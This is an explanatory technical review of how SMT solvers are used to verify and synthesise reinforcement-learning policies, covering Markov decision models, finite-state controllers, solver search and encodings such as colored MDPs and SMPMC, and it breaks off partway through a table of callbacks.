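# SMT-based verification and synthesis of reinforcement-learning policies, and how far it scales

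## Decision models, learned policies and SMT solvers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, aiming to collect as much reward as it can over time. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) belongs to a different field, automated reasoning. An SMT solver takes a logical formula about numbers, functions or other objects and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

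Researchers combine SMT solvers with reinforcement learning in two ways. Some use a solver to search for a policy when they have a complete model of the task. Others take a trained policy, usually a neural network, and use a solver to search for an input on which the policy misbehaves. Both approaches use the same few definitions.

### Models, policies and values

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a set of actions the agent can choose from. For each state and each action available there, it gives the probability of every possible next state. It also assigns rewards to states or actions. A policy that fixes an action in every state reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. The value of the policy is the expected total reward along a run of that chain.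 *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) uses this undiscounted total over runs of any length, which also covers fixed horizons and discounted rewards. If reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, once, and there are no other rewards, the value is the probability of reaching the goal.

As an example, a robot has three states: the corridor where it starts, a closet and an exit. It has two actions, forward and back. In the corridor, forward leads to the exit with probability 0.8 and to the closet with probability 0.2, while back leaves the robot where it is. In the closet, back returns it to the corridor, while forward runs it into a wall, so it stays in the closet. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run.

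Let *v* be the corridor's value under the policy "forward in the corridor, back in the closet". The closet leads straight back to the corridor, so its value is also *v*, and *v* = 0.8 + 0.2*v*, which gives *v* = 1. The policy "always forward" never leaves the closet, so the closet is worth 0 and the corridor is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Probabilistic model checkers are programs that solve large systems of such equations and report whether a probability or an expected reward is above a threshold. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, models a children's board game with about 22,500 states.

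Now suppose the robot's camera gives the same picture in the corridor and in the closet. The model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP plus a function that assigns each state an observation, which several states may share. The robot can base its choices only on observations. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation, so the robot must act the same way in the corridor and the closet. "Always forward" has value 0.8 and "always back" has value 0.

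A little memory fixes this. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) defines a finite-state controller as a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node and two functions. One function maps the current node *n* and the observation *z* to the action γ(*n*, *z*), and the other maps them to the next node δ(*n*, *z*). The robot needs two nodes. In node 0 it goes forward and switches to node 1; in node 1 it goes back and switches to node 0. It can be in the closet only while in node 1, so it always comes out again, and the value rises to 1. The controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain in which each state is a pair of a POMDP state and a controller node.

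A robot that tossed a coin at every step would also reach the exit with probability 1, and *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) defines controllers with such randomised choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude randomised controllers. Finding the best deterministic controller is NP-complete, while finding the best randomised one belongs to a class between NP and PSPACE and in practice requires non-convex optimisation with thousands of variables. Deterministic controllers also behave reproducibly, which helps with debugging. If memory is unlimited, finding the best controller is in general undecidable.

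A deterministic controller with *k* nodes chooses an action and a next node for each pair of current node and observation. There are *k* · |*Z*| such pairs, and |*A*| · *k* options for each. Even with only two nodes, four actions and ten observations, this gives 8²⁰ controllers, roughly 10¹⁸, which is too many to evaluate one at a time.

### What training produces, and what tests miss

Reinforcement learning usually starts without the transition probabilities. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, describe the classical method, Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the future reward for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for that pair towards the reward it received plus the best (discounted) estimate for the next state. This needs a table with an entry for every pair, which is impractical for chess, with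 about 10¹²⁰ states, or for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers. A deep Q-network outputs an estimated value for every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. Training therefore produces a large set of numerical weights, with no list of states to go through.

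Developers judge a learned policy mostly by its average reward over test runs, which is a poor way to detect rare disasters. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that one needs at least 1/ε test episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. They trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stay on its feet, and it still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 episodes would show no falls about 91% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing a fall requires about 330,000 episodes, more than were used for training.

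Uesato and colleagues made testing more efficient by training a predictor of failure on earlier, weaker versions of the agent and using it to choose difficult starting positions. This cut the number of episodes needed to find a fall by a factor of about 3,100 in the median case. The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final one, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes another problem, for methods that follow the reward signal. A well-trained agent earns high reward almost everywhere, so the signal gives little indication of where the agent fails.

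Failures can also be rare in ordinary play but easy to provoke on purpose. Go programs far stronger than any human lose to simple adversarial strategies. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and none withstood newly trained opponents.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) compared policies' average reward with how long they could prove them safe. The policies were decision trees for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and they computed step by step which states each policy could reach. The reward in this task already covers the safety condition completely, but they could not prove any of the policies with near-maximal average reward safe for 200 steps. For one of them, the proof reached only 27 steps. The method can raise false alarms, so a failed proof does not show that the policy would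 let the pole fall.

### Verification, synthesis and robust synthesis

*Verification* means checking whether a given policy meets a requirement, such as a value of at least some threshold ν. *Synthesis* means determining whether any policy of a certain kind meets the requirement and, if so, producing one. *Robust synthesis* means finding a single policy that meets it in every environment of a given set.

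For the robot with the ambiguous camera, we have already done the verification calculation, in which "always forward" passes at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.9. Synthesis at 0.9 has no solution among memoryless deterministic policies, but it has one among controllers with two nodes. For robust synthesis, we add a second building with the same layout but with the effects of the two actions swapped, and the robot is not told which building it is in. Each building taken alone has a memoryless policy worth 0.8, but that policy is worth 0 in the other building, so no memoryless deterministic policy is robust at any threshold above 0. The two-node controller still works in both. In the swapped building, its forward step leaves it in the corridor and its back step then reaches the exit with probability 0.8. If it lands in the closet instead, the next forward step brings it out.

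The difficulty of the three questions depends on the model. For a single policy in a finite MDP, verification amounts to solving linear equations. Synthesis is also easy if the agent sees the full state and can choose freely in each state. It becomes combinatorial when one choice binds many states, as with the shared camera picture, or when the user requires the policy to take a particular form, such as a small decision tree. Heck and colleagues note that such constraints already lead to NP-hard or coNP-hard problems, and that robustness does so even without them. For a neural network, even verification is hard, because the requirement has to hold for infinitely many inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides this problem into checks of a single decision and checks of whole runs.

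### How an SMT solver searches

An SMT solver contains a solver for a simpler problem, propositional satisfiability (SAT). Each variable in a SAT formula is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true. The formula is satisfied when all its clauses are. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) reports that SAT solvers could by then handle industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses.

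In SMT, the variables of the SAT formula stand for statements such as *x* + *y* ≤ 5. The SAT engine treats each statement only as a variable that is true or false. A separate program, the theory solver, checks whether a set of these statements can all hold together, in this case under the rules of linear arithmetic. Barrett and Tinelli's handbook chapter *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* calls this the lazy approach. It is also called DPLL(T) or CDCL(T), where CDCL stands for conflict-driven clause learning and T for the theory. *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity* (2025) names it as the main method that the solvers Z3 and cvc5 use for linear integer arithmetic, and *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) presents a new solver for real arithmetic with the same design.

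A formula with three clauses over real numbers *x* and *y* is enough to see it work:

- *x* + *y* ≤ 5
- *x* ≥ 3 or *y* ≥ 4
- *x* < 3 or *y* ≥ 3

Since *x* < 3 is the negation of *x* ≥ 3, the engine sees four true-or-false variables. One possible run goes as follows.

1. **Propagate.** The top clause has a single literal, so *x* + *y* ≤ 5 must be true.
2. **Decide.** Nothing else follows yet. The engine guesses that *x* ≥ 3 is true and marks this as a guess.
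3. **Propagate.** The guess makes *x* < 3 false, so the bottom clause now forces *y* ≥ 3. Every clause has a true literal, and as far as pure logic goes the formula looks solved.
4. **Ask the theory.** The theory solver receives *x* + *y* ≤ 5, *x* ≥ 3 and *y* ≥ 3. The last two add up to *x* + *y* ≥ 6, so no numbers fit. It returns these three literals as a conflict.
5. **Learn.** The engine adds a clause stating that at least one of the three is false. Because *x* ≥ 3 always brings *y* ≥ 3 with it, the engine can shorten this to: not *x* + *y* ≤ 5, or not *x* ≥ 3.
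6. **Backtrack.** The engine withdraws its guess. It keeps *x* + *y* ≤ 5, which never depended on the guess, and the learned clause then forces *x* < 3.
7. **Propagate and ask again.** The middle clause forces *y* ≥ 4. The theory solver finds that *x* = 1, *y* = 4 fits everything, and the solver answers "satisfiable" with these values.

If we add a fourth clause, *x* ≥ 2, then at step 7 the constraints *x* ≥ 2, *y* ≥ 4 and *x* + *y* ≤ 5 contradict each other. The solver has no guess left to withdraw, so it returns "unsatisfiable".

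The method's power comes from the learned clauses. A clause with two literals rules out a quarter of all assignments, however many variables the formula has, so a theory solver should return the smallest conflict it can find in reasonable time. Backtracking can also skip several guesses at once if the conflict did not involve them. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proved that the propositional search always ends, provided the solver does not learn and forget clauses forever, and that it ends in failure exactly when the formula has no solution. Their framework also applies to SMT.

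Barrett and Tinelli list the few services that the engine needs from the theory solver: accept a literal, check the literals it has received, explain a conflict, report literals that follow from the others, and undo the latest additions. The check may be quick and incomplete while the assignment is partial, as long as a complete check follows at the end. None of these services is specific to arithmetic. *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* (2026) describes much the same interface for arithmetic modulo a prime. In the beginner's tutorial *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2025), Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues recommend adding a new theory when a problem fits none of the existing ones.

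### Proofs, false alarms and time-outs

To prove a claim with an SMT solver, one assumes the claim's negation. For "this policy never enters the closet", the formula describes the policy and its environment and asserts that the policy enters the closet. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the claim holds. If it returns "satisfiable", the variable values it provides are a counterexample.

A verification method is *sound* if every "safe" verdict is true, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Landers and Doryab contrast exact methods built on SMT or integer programming, which are complete but slow, with methods that gain speed by *over-approximation*. An over-approximation replaces the system with a simpler one that covers all of its behaviour and possibly more. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a method that tracks only a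 range for each quantity subtracts one range from the other and gets a range of −1 to 1. It can therefore prove that the result stays below 2 but not that it stays below 0.5, though both are true.

The CartPole proofs use ranges of this kind. König and colleagues enclose the reachable states in boxes, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may only mean that a box grew too large. If their method runs out of memory before reaching a verdict, they report the number of steps proved so far as a lower bound.

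Completeness guarantees an answer only given unlimited time, but experiments have time limits. A *time-out* means that the solver gave no answer, so it is not evidence for or against the policy. Some solvers also stop before the limit without an answer. Barrett and colleagues explain that cvc5, by default, usually returns either "unsatisfiable" or "unknown" on formulas containing "for all". Robust synthesis leads to such formulas because its requirements must hold in all environments.

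Work on finite models and work on neural networks both use this architecture, but to answer different questions. SMPMC, by Heck and colleagues, adds a theory solver to Z3 that computes the value of a policy. The model is known and finite, the unknowns are the policy's choices, and "unsatisfiable" means that no policy of the permitted kind reaches the threshold. Reluplex and its successor Marabou use a theory solver for neural networks. In their case the policy is fixed, the unknown is its input, and "unsatisfiable" means that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. A solver that searches 10¹⁸ controllers for a small maze may therefore be unable to check a modest network, and checking a network does not include searching for a better policy.

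## How a policy question becomes a formula

An SMT solver looks for values of variables, so a search for a policy begins by describing policies with variables. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a beetle on a three-by-three grid. The beetle has to reach the north-east corner, the only cell with a reward. A fountain in the middle cell sprays it in a random direction. The floor tiles are red, green, blue and yellow. The beetle must always walk in the same direction on tiles of the same colour, and its directions on blue and yellow must differ.

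### Parameters and their constraint

Four variables describe a policy for the beetle: *red*, *green*, *blue* and *yellow*. Each has the value 0 (north), 1 (west), 2 (south) or 3 (east). These variables are the *controllable parameters*, and X denotes their set. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. The second rule excludes the 64 in which blue and yellow have the same direction, leaving 192 policies.

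In the harder version of the task, the beetle may start in any of the other three corners and needs one policy that works from all of them. Two more variables, *column* and *row*, give the starting cell. The beetle cannot choose their values, so they are *uncontrollable parameters*, and Y denotes the set of them.

The rules of the task become a joint constraint on X and Y, which requires that *blue* ≠ *yellow* and that (*column*, *row*) is (0, 0), (2, 0) or (0, 2). This leaves 192 × 3 = 576 combinations of policy and start. Any logical formula can serve as the constraint, as long as the number of assignments is finite.

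Parameters can also stand for the missing details of a half-written program, as in *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's examples is Herman's protocol, in which stations in a ring flip coins until they agree on which one holds a token. If the coin's bias can be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, there are nine candidate programs. Giving each station one bit of memory raises this to 648, because there are 9 × 9 ways to choose a bias for each memory value and eight ways to update the bit. If these choices can also depend on the token bits, there are 10,368 candidates, and an improved variant of the protocol has over 3 million.

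### One model for many Markov chains

Fixing all six of the beetle's parameters leaves no choice of action, so each of the 576 possible assignments gives a Markov chain. A *colored MDP* represents all these chains in one model. It consists of an MDP, the set of permitted assignments and a coloring, which labels each state-action pair with the assignments under which the agent takes that action in that state. On a blue tile, for example, the label of "east" contains all assignments with *blue* = 3. In every state, each assignment must appear in the label of exactly one action, which guarantees that a complete assignment always produces a Markov chain.

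*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) uses a simpler definition, in which each state has a colour and the policy must take the same action in all states of the same colour. That is enough for the beetle's floor. The general definition also covers actions that depend on several parameters at once, such as those that set the starting cell. To model these, one can add a state before the first move, with one action leading to each of the three corners, and label each action with the matching values of *column* and *row*.

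Different assignments can also produce the same chain. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with two parameters, each 0 or 1, whose four assignments produce only three different chains. A solver that detects such cases can discard several assignments after evaluating one.

### The sentence for the solver

The formula also has to refer to the value of a policy. Heck and colleagues introduce a predicate, *viable*, that takes a value for every parameter. It is true exactly when the resulting Markov chain has a value of at least the threshold ν. With τ for the constraint, the whole synthesis problem is then one sentence:

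∃X ∀Y: τ(X, Y) → viable(X, Y)

The formula is true if some choice of the controllable parameters gives a value of at least ν for every choice of the uncontrollable parameters that satisfies the constraint. For the beetle, with a reward of 1 at the target and ν = 1, the formula is true if a single policy reaches the target with probability 1 from all three corners. The policy that moves east on red and blue tiles and north on green and yellow tiles does this.

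The order of the quantifiers matters because "for every Y there is an X" would allow a different policy for each starting corner, which is a weaker requirement. For example, the robot in the previous section has a good memoryless deterministic policy for each of its two buildings, but no such policy is good in both.

The sentence as written would accept a forbidden policy. An assignment with *blue* = *yellow* violates the constraint for every start, and an implication with a false premise is true. Heck and colleagues avoid this by considering only values of X that the constraint permits for at least one Y. They also give a longer version of the sentence that states this condition explicitly.

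Verifying a given policy in a finite model is the special case in which X already has values. If we substitute the policy "west on red, east on green and blue, north on yellow", only "for all Y" remains, and the solver can look for a start that breaks the requirement. It finds the south-east corner, from which this beetle never reaches the target. If there is also just one environment, a model checker only has to compute the value of a single chain. With many uncontrollable parameters, however, checking even a fixed policy can require reasoning about a very large number of environments. If instead Y is empty and X is open, the sentence reduces to "there is an X", which is ordinary synthesis.

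### Observations, memory and sets of environments

A memoryless policy for a POMDP needs one controllable parameter for each observation, whose values are the available actions. States with the same observation share a parameter, as tiles of the same colour do in the beetle's grid.

For a controller with *n* memory nodes, Heck and colleagues first unroll the model by making *n* copies of each state and observation, one for each node. This gives |*S*| · *n* states and |*Z*| · *n* observations. In the larger model, choosing an action includes choosing the next node, so a memoryless policy corresponds to a controller with *n* nodes in the original model.

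A two-node controller for the robot with the ambiguous camera has four parameters, which are the action and the next node that each node selects for the shared picture. Each parameter has two values, so there are only 16 controllers, few enough to list. Starting in node 0, six of them never reach the exit, eight reach it with probability 0.8, and two reach it with probability 1. Those two alternate between forward and back, one beginning with forward and the other with back. At a threshold of 0.9, the solver can return either.

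Both also work in the building with swapped actions, because the swap turns one of them into the other. Adding an uncontrollable parameter that selects the building combines both buildings into one colored MDP. Heck and colleagues do this for any finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. Each action in the combined model pairs an environment with an original action, and its label requires Y to select that environment and X to select that action. The agent can't see which environment it is in, even if each one is fully observable on its own, and Heck and colleagues note that finding a robust policy is as hard for a set of MDPs as for a set of POMDPs.

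This notion of robustness doesn't cover an opponent who changes the environment in response to the agent, because Y has one value for the whole run. The set of environments is also finite. If an unknown probability may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, checking nine values leaves the values between them unchecked.

The memory bound is needed because no algorithm can solve the problem in general without it. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) relies on a proof by Madani and colleagues that it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that meets a given threshold. A program could try controllers with one node, then two, and so on until it finds one that meets the threshold. If none exists, the program would run forever, and no general rule can determine when to stop the search. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar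 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find finite controllers without fixing their size beforehand, by sampling decisions and learning an automaton from them. The method's guarantee holds only if the policy behind the samples can be written as a finite automaton.

Bounding the number of nodes leaves a finite set of deterministic controllers, so the problem becomes decidable. However, an "unsatisfiable" result applies only to the chosen number of nodes, and adding one more may change the result, as it did for the robot.

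A colored MDP differs from a POMDP in the policies it allows. As Andriushchenko and colleagues explain, a POMDP allows infinitely many policies, because the agent can use its entire history, whereas a colored MDP represents a finite set. Turning a POMDP into a colored MDP requires a template for the policy, such as a controller with three nodes. Some colored MDPs describe problems that cannot be interpreted as POMDPs.

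### Requiring a small decision tree

A user may want a policy that people can read. A decision tree tests one feature of the state at a time, such as "is the column at least 2?", and follows one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which contains an action. Heck and colleagues encode a tree with *N* nodes by giving each node these variables:

- a flag, which is true if the node is a leaf;
- a feature index, which selects the feature to test;
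- a number, which is the threshold of the test or, in a leaf, the action;
- the indices of the left and right child.

Further constraints ensure that the variables describe a tree. Exactly (*N* + 1)/2 nodes are leaves, and every node except the root has exactly one parent. The encoding also gives each node a function from features to actions. A leaf's function always returns the leaf's action. Any other node's function returns the result of one child's function if the node's feature is at least its threshold, and of the other child's otherwise. A last constraint requires the root's function to describe the policy.

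Suppose the beetle could see its coordinates and no longer had to follow the colour rules. A one-node tree would not be enough, because a beetle that always walks in one direction gets stuck at a wall when it starts from the south-west corner. With three nodes, the beetle can go north if its column is at least 2 and east otherwise, which takes it to the target from all three corners without entering the fountain. In general, if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for one size and finds a tree at the next possible size, that tree is provably the smallest.

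All of this goes into the constraint τ, and the predicate *viable* and the method for computing values do not change. A limit on the cost of implementing a policy can be added to τ in the same way.

### Writing the value equations into the formula

The sentence does not specify how the solver determines whether *viable* is true. The direct way is to include the value equations in the formula and let the solver's own arithmetic handle them together with the policy's choices. Heck and colleagues call such encodings monolithic.

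A simplified version of an example by Konsta and colleagues shows what the equations look like. Five cells, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row, and the goal is cell 2. An agent starts in one of the other four cells with equal probability and moves left or right. A move against the wall leaves it where it is. Each step counts as 1, and the average number of steps to the goal should be at most some limit *t*, so lower values are better.

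Let *r*₀ to *r*₄ be the expected number of steps from each cell. The formula then contains these constraints:

- *r*₂ = 0
- if the choice in cell 0 is left, *r*₀ = 1 + *r*₀; if it is right, *r*₀ = 1 + *r*₁
- if the choice in cell 1 is left, *r*₁ = 1 + *r*₀; if it is right, *r*₁ = 1 + *r*₂
- the mirror images of these for cells 3 and 4
- (*r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₃ + *r*₄)/4 ≤ *t*

Every equation is linear, and would remain so if moves sometimes failed, because the unknowns would only be multiplied by fixed probabilities. The SAT engine handles the choices as true-or-false variables, and the theory solver for linear arithmetic checks the equations, as in the small example with *x* + *y* ≤ 5. An agent that sees its cell can walk straight to the goal, with *r*₀ = 2, *r*₁ = 1, *r*₃ = 1 and *r*₄ = 2, an average of 1.5 steps.

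If the agent sees only its distance from the goal, cells 0 and 4 share one choice, "far", and cells 1 and 3 share another, "near". Suppose "near" is right, so *r*₃ = 1 + *r*₄. If "far" is left, then *r*₄ = 1 + *r*₃, which gives *r*₃ = 2 + *r*₃. If "far" is right, then *r*₄ = 1 + *r*₄. No number satisfies either equation. If "near" is left, the same happens on the other side of the goal. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable" for every limit *t*. This is correct because, under each of the four memoryless deterministic policies, an agent starting on one side of the goal moves back and forth or into the wall forever, so the expected number of steps is infinite.

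The contradiction appears because every step carries a penalty. When a policy can loop without collecting any reward, the equations may have more than one solution. For the robot that always goes back, the equation in the corridor is *v* = *v*. Any number satisfies this, so a solver could pick *v* = 1, which would mean that the robot reaches the exit even though it never moves.

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, by Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, deals with this in a related encoding for mixed-integer linear programming. This method optimises a quantity under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. The controllers may allow several actions in a state, and a variable with the value 0 or 1 records whether each action is allowed. To exclude false solutions, the encoding gives every state a rank. In a state with a positive value, every allowed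 action that earns no reward must have a possible next state of lower rank. An endless loop without reward would need ranks that fall forever, which is impossible in a finite model. The robot's corridor would need a lower rank than itself, so its value has to be 0.

A monolithic encoding is easy to write, but it makes a general-purpose solver do work that specialised methods do faster. Heck and colleagues note that linear-programming solvers are typically much slower on MDPs than the iterative methods in model checkers. Their own monolithic baseline solved far fewer benchmarks than SMPMC. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report that solving with linear real arithmetic performed worse than their own methods.

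### Products of unknowns

An agent that sees only its distance can still reach the goal if it tosses a coin. Let *a* be the probability of going left when far from the goal and *b* the probability of going left when near it. The equations become:

- *r*₀ = 1 + *a* · *r*₀ + (1 − *a*) · *r*₁
- *r*₁ = 1 + *b* · *r*₀
- *r*₃ = 1 + (1 − *b*) · *r*₄
- *r*₄ = 1 + *a* · *r*₃ + (1 − *a*) · *r*₄

With a fair coin in both cases, *r*₀ and *r*₄ are 6, *r*₁ and *r*₃ are 4, and the average is 5 steps. A deterministic controller with memory takes 2.25 steps on average and never more than three. It goes left first, and if its next reading is "far", which can only happen on the left side, it goes right from then on.

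The solver must now treat *a* and *b* as unknowns, so the equations contain products of unknowns such as *b* · *r*₀ and are no longer linear. Eliminating *r*₀ gives *r*₁ = (1 − *a* + *b*)/((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). A smaller *b* lowers *r*₁ but raises *r*₃, because the same coin is used on both sides of the goal. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) attributes the difficulty to such conflicts, in which a parameter that occurs in several places can help in one state and hurt in another.

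Formulas of this kind belong to the *existential theory of the reals*, whose sentences state that some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. Deciding whether such a sentence is true is NP-hard but can be done with polynomial memory, as *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes.

Jansen and colleagues show that the translation works in both directions. Whether suitable probabilities exist for a Markov chain can be written as a formula whose size grows only linearly with the model. Under mild conditions, such a formula can also be turned into a Markov chain that reaches its target with sufficient probability exactly when the formula holds, even if the chain can have no loops and only *x* and 1 − *x* as unknown probabilities. A better encoding therefore won't make the problem easy in general. The main exception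 is when the number of unknown probabilities is fixed, in which case the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

One way to avoid the products is to restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/*M* for a whole number *M*, as Dräger and colleagues do. This makes the constraints linear again. A larger *M* gives a closer approximation but a larger problem. The same restriction allows randomised policies to be encoded in a colored MDP, whose parameters have finitely many values.

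### Choosing sensors and a policy together

The most detailed recent test of monolithic encodings comes from a design problem. Konsta and colleagues ask which sensors an agent needs to reach its goal quickly enough. In a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, an agent that always knows its position needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors in the two cells above the goal achieve the same average, because the agent can go down where it finds a sensor and right everywhere else. With the sensors in the top middle and top right cells, the best average is 2.75 steps.

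The sensor positions are also controllable parameters, and the solver has to find them together with the policy. Konsta and colleagues study two versions. In one, the designer switches on a limited number of sensors, each of which reveals its exact cell. In the other, the designer freely divides the states into a limited number of groups, and the agent sees only which group it is in. Both versions are undecidable for agents with unlimited memory. For memoryless policies, the second version is NP-complete if the policy is deterministic and as hard as the existential theory of the reals if it may randomise.

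The original version of these encodings represented every yes-or-no choice by a real number restricted to 0 and 1, so even the choice of a sensor involved products. To make the encodings faster, *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) replaces these numbers with true-or-false variables. For a deterministic policy, the equation for a state becomes a set of rules such as "if this state belongs to group 1 and the action for group 1 is left, then *v* = 1 + …", and the products disappear. For a randomised policy, the products of probabilities and values remain.

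Their second change replaces each equation with an inequality, so the number assigned to a state must be at least 1 plus the average of the next states' numbers. These numbers may overestimate the expected number of steps but can't underestimate it, so if their average is within the limit, the true average is too. The exact values also satisfy the inequalities, so no solution is lost. In the original encoding with real numbers, this change made 6 of 18 instances up to eight times faster to solve.

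Other changes were less reliable. Solving first without the limit on sensors and adding it afterwards made the original encoding about 15 times faster, but did not bring the same gain to the version with true-or-false variables. Zvizdenco and colleagues also tried different orders for four categories of constraints. Reordering doesn't change the formula's meaning, but it changed the running time by more than 25%, and the solver solved fewer instances with the new orders than with the original one. The order did not affect proofs that no solution exists. The team stayed with Z3 version 4.13.0 because later releases were slower on these problems. Running times of such encodings therefore depend partly on the solver's version and on arbitrary features of the input, such as the order of the constraints.

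With both main changes, most instances ran far faster, often by a factor of about a thousand. The exception was a 400-state grid, where the time rose from 19 to 31 seconds. The largest solvable models grew by factors between 1 and about 77. All runs had a three-minute limit on a laptop-class processor.

Randomised policies remained difficult. For each model, Zvizdenco and colleagues tried three limits on the average number of steps: twice the optimum, exactly the optimum, and below the optimum. The solver timed out on the loosest limit in five of six cases, even though that limit has the most solutions. For a line of 249 cells that the designer could divide into two groups, the solver needed 0.27 seconds at the optimum and 0.03 seconds to prove that nothing better exists, but found no answer within three minutes at twice the optimum. Perhaps a tight limit restricts the arithmetic so much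 that most values follow at once. Deterministic policies did not show this effect, and the solver handled all of their test cases in less than 0.1 seconds.

The largest gain came from giving up the joint encoding. Zvizdenco and colleagues first solve the fully observable MDP, which is easy, and note which actions are optimal in each state. In the nine-cell grid, both right and down are optimal in the four cells at the top left, only down in the two cells above the goal, and only right in the two cells to the left of the goal. The method keeps states with the same optimal actions together, so it has only three groups to distribute, and with two observations there are three ways to do this. It ranks these candidates by how far the states sharing an observation have optimal actions in common, then gives them to the solver one at a time, with the observations already fixed. The study's line,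 grid and maze models produce at most 966 candidates. If there are enough observations for optimal behaviour, one candidate is enough.

The sizes below are for the version in which the designer divides the states freely, with just enough observations for optimal behaviour.

| Largest model solved (states) | Line | Grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policy, joint encoding | 10,001 | 1,296 | 846 |
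| Deterministic policy, decomposition | 200,001 | 160,801 | 200,011 |
| Randomised policy, joint encoding | 1,001 | 400 | 266 |
| Randomised policy, decomposition | 100,001 | 100,489 | 100,001 |

The decomposition also took less than a hundredth of a second to solve each of the problems with loose limits on which the joint encoding had timed out. These conditions were favourable, because the states can be grouped using an optimal policy for the fully visible model. With one observation fewer than optimal behaviour requires, the solvable models were much smaller. The two reported examples are a grid of 49 cells and a maze with 25 columns.

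The method can also miss solutions. Zvizdenco and colleagues construct a model in which two states have the same optimal action, but an agent with only two observations has to tell them apart to avoid a trap. The decomposition never separates states that share an optimal action, so when it runs out of candidates it returns "unknown". Their implementation then falls back on the full joint encoding.

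## A theory solver that computes the value of a policy

With a monolithic encoding, Z3 must both choose a policy and solve the equations for its value. In SMPMC, the method of Heck and colleagues, Z3 only chooses the policy. The formula refers to the policy's value through a single true-or-false statement, and the model checker Storm computes that value.

### A theory with one predicate

In SMT, a theory determines which statements about its symbols are true. Linear arithmetic, for example, makes 2 + 3 ≤ 5 true and 2 + 3 ≤ 4 false. The theory in SMPMC has one symbol of its own, the predicate *viable* from the previous section. For each permitted assignment θ, the theory contains the fact *viable*(θ) if the Markov chain that θ selects reaches the threshold ν, and ¬*viable*(θ) otherwise. Whatever follows logically from these facts is also true in the theory. The beetle's theory has 192 facts,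 one for each permitted policy, or 576 with three possible starts.

The colored MDP and the threshold determine all these facts in advance, but listing them would be impossible for many of the problems that Heck and colleagues solve, which have more than 10¹⁰⁰ assignments. The theory solver instead evaluates assignments, or whole sets of them, during the search.

The constraint τ consists of ordinary statements about bounded integers, which Z3 handles with its own procedures. The formula therefore has no variables for the values of states and no transition probabilities. If the fountain sprayed the beetle north more often than south, only the model given to Storm would change.

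### How Z3 calls the theory solver

Z3 has built-in solvers for common theories such as arithmetic. For other theories, it offers a pluggable user solver (Bjørner and Nachmanson, *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*), usually called a *user propagator*. This is a set of callbacks, functions that Z3 calls when certain events occur in its search. A callback can report a conflict or add a new formula. SMPMC uses the version from *Satisfiability Modulo Custom Theories in Z3* (Bjørner, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2023).

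*User-Propagation for Custom Theories in SMT Solving* (Bjørner, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, demonstrates the idea on the puzzle of placing *n* queens on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another. The usual encoding includes rules that forbid attacks between every pair of queens. With the user propagator, the formula omits these rules. Instead, whenever Z3 fixes the position of a queen, a callback compares it with the queens already on the board and reports any attacking pair as a conflict. To find one solution with 60 queens, Z3 needed about 19 megabytes of memory with this approach, compared with 84 and 128 megabytes for two encodings that state all the rules in advance. The approach did not always save time, and one of the two versions with callbacks performed poorly when listing all solutions.

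SMPMC relies on four callbacks.

| Callback | When Z3 calls it | What SMPMC does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A parameter has received a value | Checks the partial assignment for a conflict |
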